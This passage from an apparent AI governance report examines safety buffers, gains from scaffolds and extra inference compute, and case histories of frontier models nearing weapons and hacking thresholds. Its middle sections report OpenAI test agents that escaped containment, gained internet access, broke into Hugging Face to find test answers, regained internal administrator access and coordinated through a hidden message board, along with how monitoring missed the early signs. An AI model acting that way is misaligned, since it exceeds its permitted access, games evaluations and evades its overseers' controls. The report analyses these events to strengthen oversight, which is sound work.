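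- **How would the developer notice that AI was speeding up its research?** A measure that works only after the next model exists gives its answer too late.
- **How accurate were its last few forecasts?** The developer should publish what it predicted for each model alongside what it found, and shorten the interval when models keep beating the prediction.

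## Gains made after a model has been assessed

An assessment can go out of date even if nobody trains a new model. People can fine-tune a finished model on examples of a particular task, give it a tool such as a web browser, or write a better scaffold for it. They can also let it work longer on each answer, run it many times and keep the best result, or have several copies work together. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a scaffold called Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

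METR pointed out in 2024 that gains made after an assessment can come from the developer itself before its next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone has stolen the weights.

### Converting a gain into training compute

A ten-point rise on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point rise on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put post-training enhancements on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

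1. Measure the score of a model trained with a given amount of compute.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide that amount by the original compute.

In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, and a second model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked one. Together they outscored a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion weights that answered alone. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

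| Enhancement | Tested on | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | over 9x | none | 10x |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic, dates | over 20x | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Mathematics | over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |
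| Scaffold that searches through many attempts | Coding | over 10x | none | 80x |
| Six techniques for training on and selecting code | Coding | about 6x | 0.45% | under 2x |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which would put most of these techniques within the 1 percent allowance in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A tenth of 1 percent of that is $50,000, the budget of Karnofsky's hypothetical weapon-maker. The figure excludes labour, and newer models can cost far more to train.

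The survey relied on other researchers' published results, so many of its figures are rough lower bounds. Those researchers also had a reason to report the tests on which their technique did best. Some of the large models in the comparisons had too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the enhancement look better. A very large gain can simply mean that more compute barely helps on that test. Fitting a trend line to one set of mathematics results gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues regarded as implausible.

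The method also fails when a model cannot do the task at all without a scaffold, since no amount of extra training would let it run a command on a computer it cannot access. Much of the dangerous work developers now worry about is impossible without a scaffold, which is one reason recent studies report results in benchmark points or hours of human work and leave readers to convert them into compute.

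### What scaffolds and computing time have added since

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained many of its techniques into their models. The biggest example is step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same method to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for earlier OpenAI models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which it treated as o1's predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and models, the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

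Epoch AI also tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and extra thinking time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can answer with or without extended thinking. It estimated that the two contributed about equally, so if the total was 10x, each was worth roughly 3x. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an earlier model with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI calls plausible but cannot confirm.

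Scaffolds have recently added much less, at least when testers compare one competent scaffold with another. METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general-purpose scaffolds and in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. The commercial products did no better. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5 percent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance would explain.

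A public leaderboard suggests much larger effects. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent on TerminalBench's command-line tasks in Claude Code, 74.7 percent in a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8 percent in another called ForgeCode. A developer's blog is weak evidence, and scaffold builders may have tuned their products to this public test. But an attacker can also tune a scaffold to one target. Google's Project Naptime, the scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo so much better at exploiting software flaws, was built for a single purpose. METR's comparison is therefore a better guide to the gains from general improvements in scaffolds, while the leaderboard may be a better guide to what a determined specialist could do.

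A better scaffold can also make a model cheaper to use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40x between scaffolds. An attacker with a fixed budget could then make many more attempts.

The largest recent gains come from more computing time. As the section on testing described, a token budget 20 times larger let frontier models complete hacking tasks about seven times longer. For another recent model, AISI reports that a larger budget raised the task length from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. AISI expects more people to be able to afford larger budgets as tokens get cheaper, so a model's practical ability can rise after its assessment even if nobody invents a new technique. AISI cautions that it could not measure precisely how much of its results came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

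### One gain against the buffer

In Anthropic's 2023 example, a model that sets off the alert could, in the worst case, be only 1.5x below the capability threshold. If someone then found an enhancement worth 3x, which is Epoch AI's estimate for extended thinking, the model would be 2x over the threshold. A released model that had narrowly missed the alert would still have the full 6x margin below the threshold. A 3x gain would leave it below, but a gain as large as the first reasoning models brought would put it 1.7x over.

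Gains from computing time need a conversion first. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computing time at use

Under Ord's rule, 10 times the computing time is equivalent to about 5 times the training compute (10^0.7). Ord bases the rule on studies that put the exponent between 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI's estimate for extended thinking suggests an exponent near the bottom of that range, since the model used 10 to 20 times as many tokens for a gain equivalent to about 3 times the training compute.

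| Buffer to use up | Extra computing time needed at 0.7 | Extra computing time needed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.8x | 2.3x |
| 6x | 13x | 36x |

At either rate, doubling or tripling the budget uses up the 1.5x. If the price of a token fell to a quarter, an attacker could buy four times as many for the same money, equivalent to 2x to 2.6x the training compute. These gains apply only if the model's score was still rising at the budget the developer tested. If it had levelled off, more tokens would add little unless somebody found a better way to use them.

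### When gains do not multiply

Multiplying the gains from every known technique would give an implausibly large margin. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements used on the same task yield much less than the product of their individual gains, although they had too little data to measure this. For example, when the researchers added the six coding techniques in the table one at a time, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but two techniques accounted for almost all of the rise and three slightly lowered the score.

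Techniques overlap when they correct the same weakness. Asking a model to reason step by step helps if it would otherwise answer at once, but a reasoning model already works that way, so a developer should not add the 2023 figure of 9x to the margin for one. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate on METR's tasks far more than METR's later attempts to improve the model did. Epoch AI expects developers to build the gains from cooperation between models into the models themselves, because many such arrangements depend on elaborate prompts and future models will probably be trained to work together.

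But a newer model may also have more to gain. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped larger models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. AISI's hacking tests showed that newer models also gain more from computing time. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in advanced mathematics, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earliest. A developer therefore has to subtract from its allowance the gains a new model already has and measure the remaining ones again, because last year's allowance could be too large or too small.

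An enhancement can be dangerous even if it is narrow. Davidson and colleagues cite researchers who connected a model to robotic laboratory equipment for synthesising chemicals. Such a change might leave general benchmark scores unchanged and still bring the model much closer to a weapons threshold.

### Hosted, stolen and open models

How much a safety plan must allow for these gains depends on who holds the weights. If a model is hosted, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can test the model again, withdraw a feature, limit how often people use it, or take it offline. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer that monitors requests and answers for dangerous new uses may need a smaller safety buffer. The buffer must still cover gains made before the developer notices and acts, and the developer cannot take back help that someone has already received.

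Customers of a hosted model can retrain it only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows, but they can still write scaffolds and buy more tokens. The developer can also add tools or longer thinking time, and because it decides when to launch these changes, it can test the improved version first.

If someone steals the weights, the developer loses these controls over the copy. The thief can remove its refusals, run it without filters and apply every technique that anyone publishes later. The developer may not know about the theft, and restricting the hosted version does not affect the copy.

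A developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, immediately loses control of the model. It can remove the model from its own site but cannot recall the copies. Many more people will look for improvements than if a single thief had the weights, and people with little skill can use the improvements that others publish. The developer's safety argument then depends almost entirely on the model being unable to do the dangerous thing, now and with later enhancements.

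The table shows how the required margin differs, assuming that people find enhancements for a fixed model worth either 2x or 4x a year. The hosted model's developer tests every three months, takes a month to run the tests and needs another month to restrict the model, so the gains accumulate for five months.

| Setting | Margin at 2x a year | Margin at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, restricted within five months | 1.3x | 1.8x |
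| Copy outside the developer's control for one year | 2x | 4x |
| For two years | 4x | 16x |
| For three years | 8x | 64x |

These margins cover only later enhancements, so testing errors require an additional margin. Assuming steady growth is also a simplification, because gains for an old model probably level off, while a discovery like reasoning training can produce a sudden jump.

Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of gain to put in this table. Davidson and colleagues recommended measuring the rate and finding out whether the total gain has a ceiling, which would tell a developer releasing open weights how large a margin is enough. Eli and Joel drafted a forecast, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, partly to inform safety policies, but described much of it as guesswork.

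For a stolen or open model, the margin has to last until the capability is no longer dangerous, perhaps because defenders have adapted to it. A stolen model needs at least as large a margin as an open one if the thief can improve it equally well. But a group able to steal weights from a well-guarded company probably won't be novices. Unless the group passes the copy on, the threshold that matters is the one for how much the model adds to experts' abilities.

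Ord argues that if most future gains come from using more computing to run a model, stolen and open weights will both matter less, because whoever holds them must also pay for that computing. This is convincing about anyone who wants to run a model at the scale of a commercial service, but less reassuring about a single attack. As Ord notes, someone can afford a very large increase in computing, perhaps 100,000 times, if they apply it to only a few important tasks.

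### Capability bought when the model is used

The same calculation led Ord to conclude that computing time at use could break the strategy of regulating models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26 until the government rescinded it in January 2025. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual computing time. At a rate of 0.7, this is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by about 630, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. Even at a rate of 0.5, it performs like one trained with 10^26.

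Ord himself notes the main limit on this, which is that many techniques reach a plateau where more computing doesn't help, and researchers need considerable work to get past it. He expected this to change quickly, and pointed to an OpenAI model that used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Later experiments partly support him. The systems in *When Agents Slow Down* were still improving at 100 million tokens, but eventually gained less from each further tenfold increase. Where progress levels off also depends on the model, however. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well short of the goal, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. So a weak model with an enormous token budget may not match a strong one, which makes Ord's example less likely for weak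 models. The larger risk is that people will do much more with a model that was already close to a threshold.

Another reply is that training compute was only ever meant to pick out which models to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common first measure for identifying models that need further oversight and evaluation. A threshold used this way does not have to measure danger precisely, but it does have to be low enough to catch the dangerous models, and Ord's example falls below it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to examine many harmless models.

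Ord suggests keeping the high threshold for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra computing time. He admits this is more complicated and gives regulators fewer clear lines. Counting computing time directly would be harder still, because the danger would depend on how each person uses the model.

Ord's objection applies less to developers' own plans, because their thresholds describe what a model can do. It still applies to plans that test models on a small budget, and to plans that schedule tests by training compute, since giving a model more computing time after training would not trigger a test. A developer can fix both problems without changing the threshold by testing with as large a budget as the most serious attacker could afford and repeating the tests when that budget grows.

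### Questions to put to a plan

- **Which gains after the assessment does the buffer cover?** The plan should list scaffolds, new tools, further fine-tuning and computing time separately, and say which of them the tests already included.
- **Does a new tool, scaffold or thinking mode require a fresh assessment?** The developer controls when it launches one, so it can test the improved version first.
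- **How recent are the measurements behind the allowance?** Figures from 2023 may include gains that current models already have, and miss gains that only current models can make.
- **How large a budget did the developer assume an attacker has?** It should reconsider the figure as tokens get cheaper.
- **Can the developer restrict the model, and how quickly?** For a hosted model, the plan should say who watches for dangerous new uses and how long a restriction takes.
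- **What if the weights are stolen?** A margin that relies on later reassessment protects nobody from the stolen copy.
- **If the developer will publish the weights, how many years of improvement does the margin cover?** The developer cannot correct a mistake after release, so it should give a figure and explain where it comes from.

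## How much warning there was in the cases so far

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported models at or near a capability threshold for weapons or hacking. The dates in the table come from the companies' announcements. Lead time runs from the first published warning to the day the company said it had a model that had reached the threshold, or that it could no longer rule this out.

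| Case | First published warning | Threshold reached or not ruled out | Safeguards in place | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (weapons) | February 2025 | May 2025, not ruled out | May 2025, at launch | about 3 months |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (biology) | February 2025 | July 2025, treated as reached | July 2025, at launch | about 5 months |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (hacking) | 2025, alert threshold reached | not reported as reached | work speeded up after the alert | cannot be measured |
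| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (hacking, "High") | December 2025 | February 5, 2026, treated as reached | at launch, but disputed for internal use | about 2 months |
| OpenAI, Astra (hacking, "Critical") | August 7, 2026 | not ruled out August 7, declared reached September 1 | September 1, 2026 | none |
| OpenAI, internal research model (attack on Hugging Face) | none | no rating published with the disclosure | after the attack | none |

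The biology warnings came months ahead, while the latest hacking warning came at the same time as the capability. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, and the two dangers differ in how easily a developer can test for them.

### Weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but said that models in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the safeguards in place in anticipation. In May it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard.

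In response, Anthropic added classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons. These are separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, scanned past conversations, and planned to train new classifiers on whatever got through. To stop theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which works because the files are so large that stealing them would mean moving a conspicuous amount of data.

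Three months understates how long Anthropic took to prepare its ASL-3 safeguards. It wrote a detailed ASL-3 standard in September 2023, 20 months before it switched the safeguards on, and published research on its classifiers shortly before it launched Sonnet 3.7. If effective compute grows 15x a year, three months of further training uses up 2x of a safety buffer, while 20 months would use up about 90x. Anthropic did not spend all 20 months building, so the real response time lies somewhere in between, and a developer that starts from nothing at the alert should not plan on three months.

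The safeguards were also unfinished when Anthropic activated them. It called the limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected people to find new jailbreaks. Its security measures were meant to withstand sophisticated criminals and similar groups, but not the most capable states.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it reserved the right to relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model had not. It is therefore hard to count this case as a success for early warning. The safeguards were in place at launch, but if the model was not dangerous, a much later warning would have led to the same outcome.

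### Biology at OpenAI and alerts at Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous capabilities. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would mean a High rating. In June it described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was preparing. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help, so the rating was a precaution, like Anthropic's.

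Both companies had enough notice to time their responses to a product launch, but neither date shows when a model first had the ability. A company gives a precautionary rating when it is no longer confident that its model is safe, which may be well before or some time after the model gains the ability.

Google's reports are closer to the sequence Dragan and colleagues promised in 2024, in which an alert comes first and leaves time to act. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with hacking but not the capability threshold. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons.

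A working early-warning system would produce these alerts, but Google would also have seen them if it had set its alert level far too low, or if its testers had underestimated a model that had already reached the capability threshold. The size of the gap between the alert and the threshold will only become clear once a later model reaches the threshold and somebody establishes when it did.

### From High to Critical in hacking

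OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was preparing as though each new model might reach its "High" level of hacking ability. On February 5, 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. That gave about two months' notice, but critics disputed whether all the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's policy called for protection during heavy internal use against models that deceive or work against their developers. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if a model combined High hacking ability with the capacity to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

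There was no comparable notice for the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 183 days after the first High rating, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It published quickly, but a warning that a model may already have crossed the threshold gives no time to prepare beforehand.

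On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI spent the 25 days between the two announcements gathering evidence and strengthening safeguards. Those days don't count as lead time, because when the first tests raised concern, the model probably already had most of the ability that the later tests revealed.

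The warning came early enough for OpenAI to finish its protections against outside misuse before releasing Astra, but it came late for the company's own use of the model. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, and on August 7 OpenAI had to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The pause prevented a larger overshoot but could not undo anything that had happened before the warning.

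### Which models attacked Hugging Face

By then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking ability, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. On July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

The first disclosure, by OpenAI (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to that prototype, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data. Both models ran without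 the full safeguards that customers' versions have.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High at the time. It published no rating for the prototype when it disclosed the attack. It called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not rated the prototype Critical by September 1.

Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI reports that on July 19 a different internal model from the same family regained administrator access to a system inside OpenAI, using material that other agents had left behind. OpenAI had trained this model differently from Astra in the later stages. The incident happened 19 days before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra.

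Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted three outside experts who either thought the attack probably met OpenAI's definition of Critical or wanted the company to explain why it did not. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. He also thought this was open to dispute, because the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether those in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating.

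Agents in separate test runs shared discoveries through an improvised message board, which OpenAI says let them do far more than one agent might have achieved. A lone agent might have fallen short of the threshold while hundreds working together passed it. In that case, the attack would reflect a large elicitation gap, because a test that scores one agent at a time would have missed what the group could do.

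The stronger argument is about consistency. OpenAI raised the alarm over Astra because it could not rule out Critical, a lower standard than proving the model had reached it. The prototype had helped break into a well-known company by chaining previously unknown flaws without human direction. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for the prototype either after July 20, whatever a full assessment would have shown.

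### A failure to contain or a failure to detect?

OpenAI's main explanation is that containment failed. The agents were supposed to have no internet access but found a way to get it. The company had deliberately turned off some safeguards because the test was meant to show the most the models could do. OpenAI says tests it ran afterward indicate that the safeguards on customers' versions would have prevented the attack. That is plausible, but the company was assessing itself and already knew what had happened.

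Better containment would probably have stopped the attack even if nobody had known how capable the prototype was. But OpenAI had also had signs of that capability for weeks.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents have reached the internet; around this time an internal team notices some disallowed access | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop | 14 before |
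| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal system; OpenAI takes it offline | 6 before |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | 4 before |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 after |

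Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to notice the warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

The events of June and early July were also evidence about capability, because agents had found an unknown flaw in a commercial product and used it to take administrator control. If a tester had reported this as a benchmark result, it would have been a reason to ask whether the model was approaching Critical. But the report came through a security team, and it led to repairs and a restart.

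The containment failed, and OpenAI had not recognised that the model it was testing was too capable for it. The two failures are connected because OpenAI's framework ties the strictest safeguards during development to a Critical rating. If OpenAI has not noticed that a model is approaching Critical, it has less reason to build an environment that could contain a Critical model.

In any early-warning evaluation of hacking, testers remove a model's refusals and give it hard targets before they know how dangerous it is. If the only alert is the test result, it comes too late to guide the choice of safeguards for the test itself, so the developer has to choose them using a forecast or an earlier model's scores. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) drew the lesson that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone.

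### How long the responses took

The Hugging Face and Astra cases provide more precise response times than the launches of 2025, because OpenAI announced individual steps.

| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Stopping all training and use of the prototype | 5 days after OpenAI traced the attack; it found and shut down another version from the same family 4 days later |
| Requiring monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | in force by August 18, 29 days after tracing the attack |
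| Making the environment for the largest training run secure enough to restart | 21 days after the Astra alarm |
| Preparing Astra's safeguards for release | 25 days after the Astra alarm |
| Monitoring all internal use with tools | in place by November 18, about 4 months after tracing the attack |

OpenAI's response of three or four weeks, which looks fast beside Anthropic's, built on earlier work. OpenAI had been strengthening its hacking safeguards since February, and much of the work on its research systems began after the attack, before the Astra alarm. Counting from July 20, Astra's safeguards took 43 days. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which kept them from growing stronger in the meantime. A developer that had neither done the earlier work nor paused would have needed a wider margin.

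The safeguards had drawbacks that might tempt a company to delay them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

Safeguards that are "in place" may also be incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks are supposed to catch the rest. In September, after OpenAI had judged its training environment safe enough to restart the large run, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions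 during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The September incident is better evidence for the new monitoring than OpenAI's replay of the July attack. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the July events in mind, which it could not have done for the September incident.

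In June, staff had an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue, so faster alerts would not have been enough. OpenAI has since changed its rule for serious alerts. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This shortens the time the company spends deciding whether to respond, provided that staff follow the rule even when a pause would be expensive.

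Accounts differ on how widely OpenAI monitored its models before July. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI said only that it had concentrated on internal use and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. On either account, a developer could have had excellent monitoring of the models it considered most dangerous and still have missed this one.

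### Crossings that nobody records

The companies chose almost all the dates in these cases, since they decide when to run the tests, what counts as reaching a threshold and when to publish. The ratings of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex all came with product launches, probably not by coincidence. A company has to state a position when it publishes a system card, but its staff may already have been using the model for weeks. The published lead times therefore measure warning before release and overstate the warning before internal use.

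A precautionary rating can also make a company's record look better than its knowledge justifies. If the company treats a threshold as reached without being sure, nobody needs to find out when the model actually crossed it. This is a sensible protection, but it leaves no way to learn whether the alert came months early or months late.

The worst cases may be unknown, because if a model crosses a threshold without anyone noticing, the developer reports a low rating and nothing contradicts it. Hugging Face had detected an intruder, investigated and published before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. A quieter attack on a less watchful company might have left OpenAI with an unexplained security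 alert.

Some of the earlier activity came to light only later. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used login credentials they had found online to set up a page on Hugging Face. OpenAI described this publicly on August 26.

There are many more incidents than these. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint says the company told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, which it said every major AI laboratory had identified.

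IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims. The complaint dates one incident, in which OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, to June 2026, but IBTimes UK does not report when OpenAI discovered it. Without a discovery date for each incident, outsiders cannot work out the usual detection delay or tell whether the Hugging Face case was typical or unusually slow.

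### Questions to put to a plan

- **When did the developer's last alert sound, and how long did each safeguard then take?** The answer should start from the day work began, and should separate filters, monitoring, access limits and protection of the weights.
- **Did the alert come before the model reached the threshold, or only when the developer could no longer rule it out?** A plan that counts the second as early warning has no lead time.
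- **What protects the test itself?** The developer should choose safeguards for a new model that would hold if the model turned out to be at the next level up.
- **Does the plan rate research models that the company never intends to release?** The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack shows why it should.
- **Do security incidents count as evidence of capability?** If a model breaks into an internal system, the people who rate it should hear about it before testing resumes.
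- **Who can stop a run, and what happens if they are unsure?** A fixed deadline for pausing is better than a decision made afresh at each alert.
- **Does the developer publish when it discovered each incident, as well as when it happened?** Both dates are necessary to judge how quickly it would notice the next one.

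## What the published frameworks promise and whether they justify their margins

Usually nobody can say when a past model crossed a threshold, so a developer has to justify its safety margin with evidence it can show in advance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published plans, and the same questions apply to each. Does the plan state a margin, and in what unit? Did anyone derive or measure the number? What triggers a new round of tests? When does the developer revise the margin, and does anyone outside the company check it?

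Of the three, only Anthropic ever published a number for the buffer itself, and it withdrew that number after thirteen months.

### Where the 6x came from

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic justified its 6x buffer only by saying that it was larger than the 4x growth the company allowed between tests. A buffer of 5x or 20x would also have met that condition. Anthropic wanted the extra room so that training could continue safely during an evaluation, but it did not say how long an evaluation would take or how fast the model would grow in that time. It also expected that more dangerous levels might need a more conservative buffer to allow for progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. It therefore knew that such progress belonged in the calculation, but it published no allowance for techniques not yet invented.

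Testers cannot use a buffer until someone turns it into a test score. Anthropic did this for one danger, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The test was a set of tasks, each taking an expert 2 to 8 hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to undefended computers or secretly changing how an open model behaves. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it triggered the alert if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic said it chose the 50 percent threshold to implement the safety buffer.

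The document does not connect the 50 percent alert to the 6x buffer. To do so, Anthropic would have needed to know how quickly the pass rate rises with effective compute and at what pass rate a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the pass rate rises by 20 percentage points with each 4x of effective compute. A 6x buffer is then worth about 26 points (20 × log 6 / log 4), so an alert at 50 percent would suit a model that becomes dangerous at 76 percent. If the pass rate rises by 40 points with each 4x, the buffer is worth about 52 points, and the corresponding danger level would be 102 percent, which is above the test's maximum.

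Anthropic also used the same 50 percent twice in the policy, to define the capability threshold in the main text and as the early alert in the appendix. Read literally, the policy puts the alert and the threshold at the same point, so the buffer is zero. Anthropic probably meant that the threshold covered only "early signs" of self-replication and that the real danger was some way beyond it, but then the 6x was the distance to a point that nobody had defined.

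The policy was cautious mainly because it counted one success in ten tries as a pass. It listed five placeholder tasks, and a model had to pass three to set off the alert. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on every task would set it off about three times in four, and a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would do so about one time in three. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10 percent success rate could probably be improved easily. This is a sensible allowance for the elicitation gap, although nobody can say how much effective compute it corresponds to.

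Anthropic published no alert score for weapons. It planned to describe the threats, then the abilities that would make them worse, and then the warning signs to test for.

### What happened when Anthropic tried to apply it

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer.

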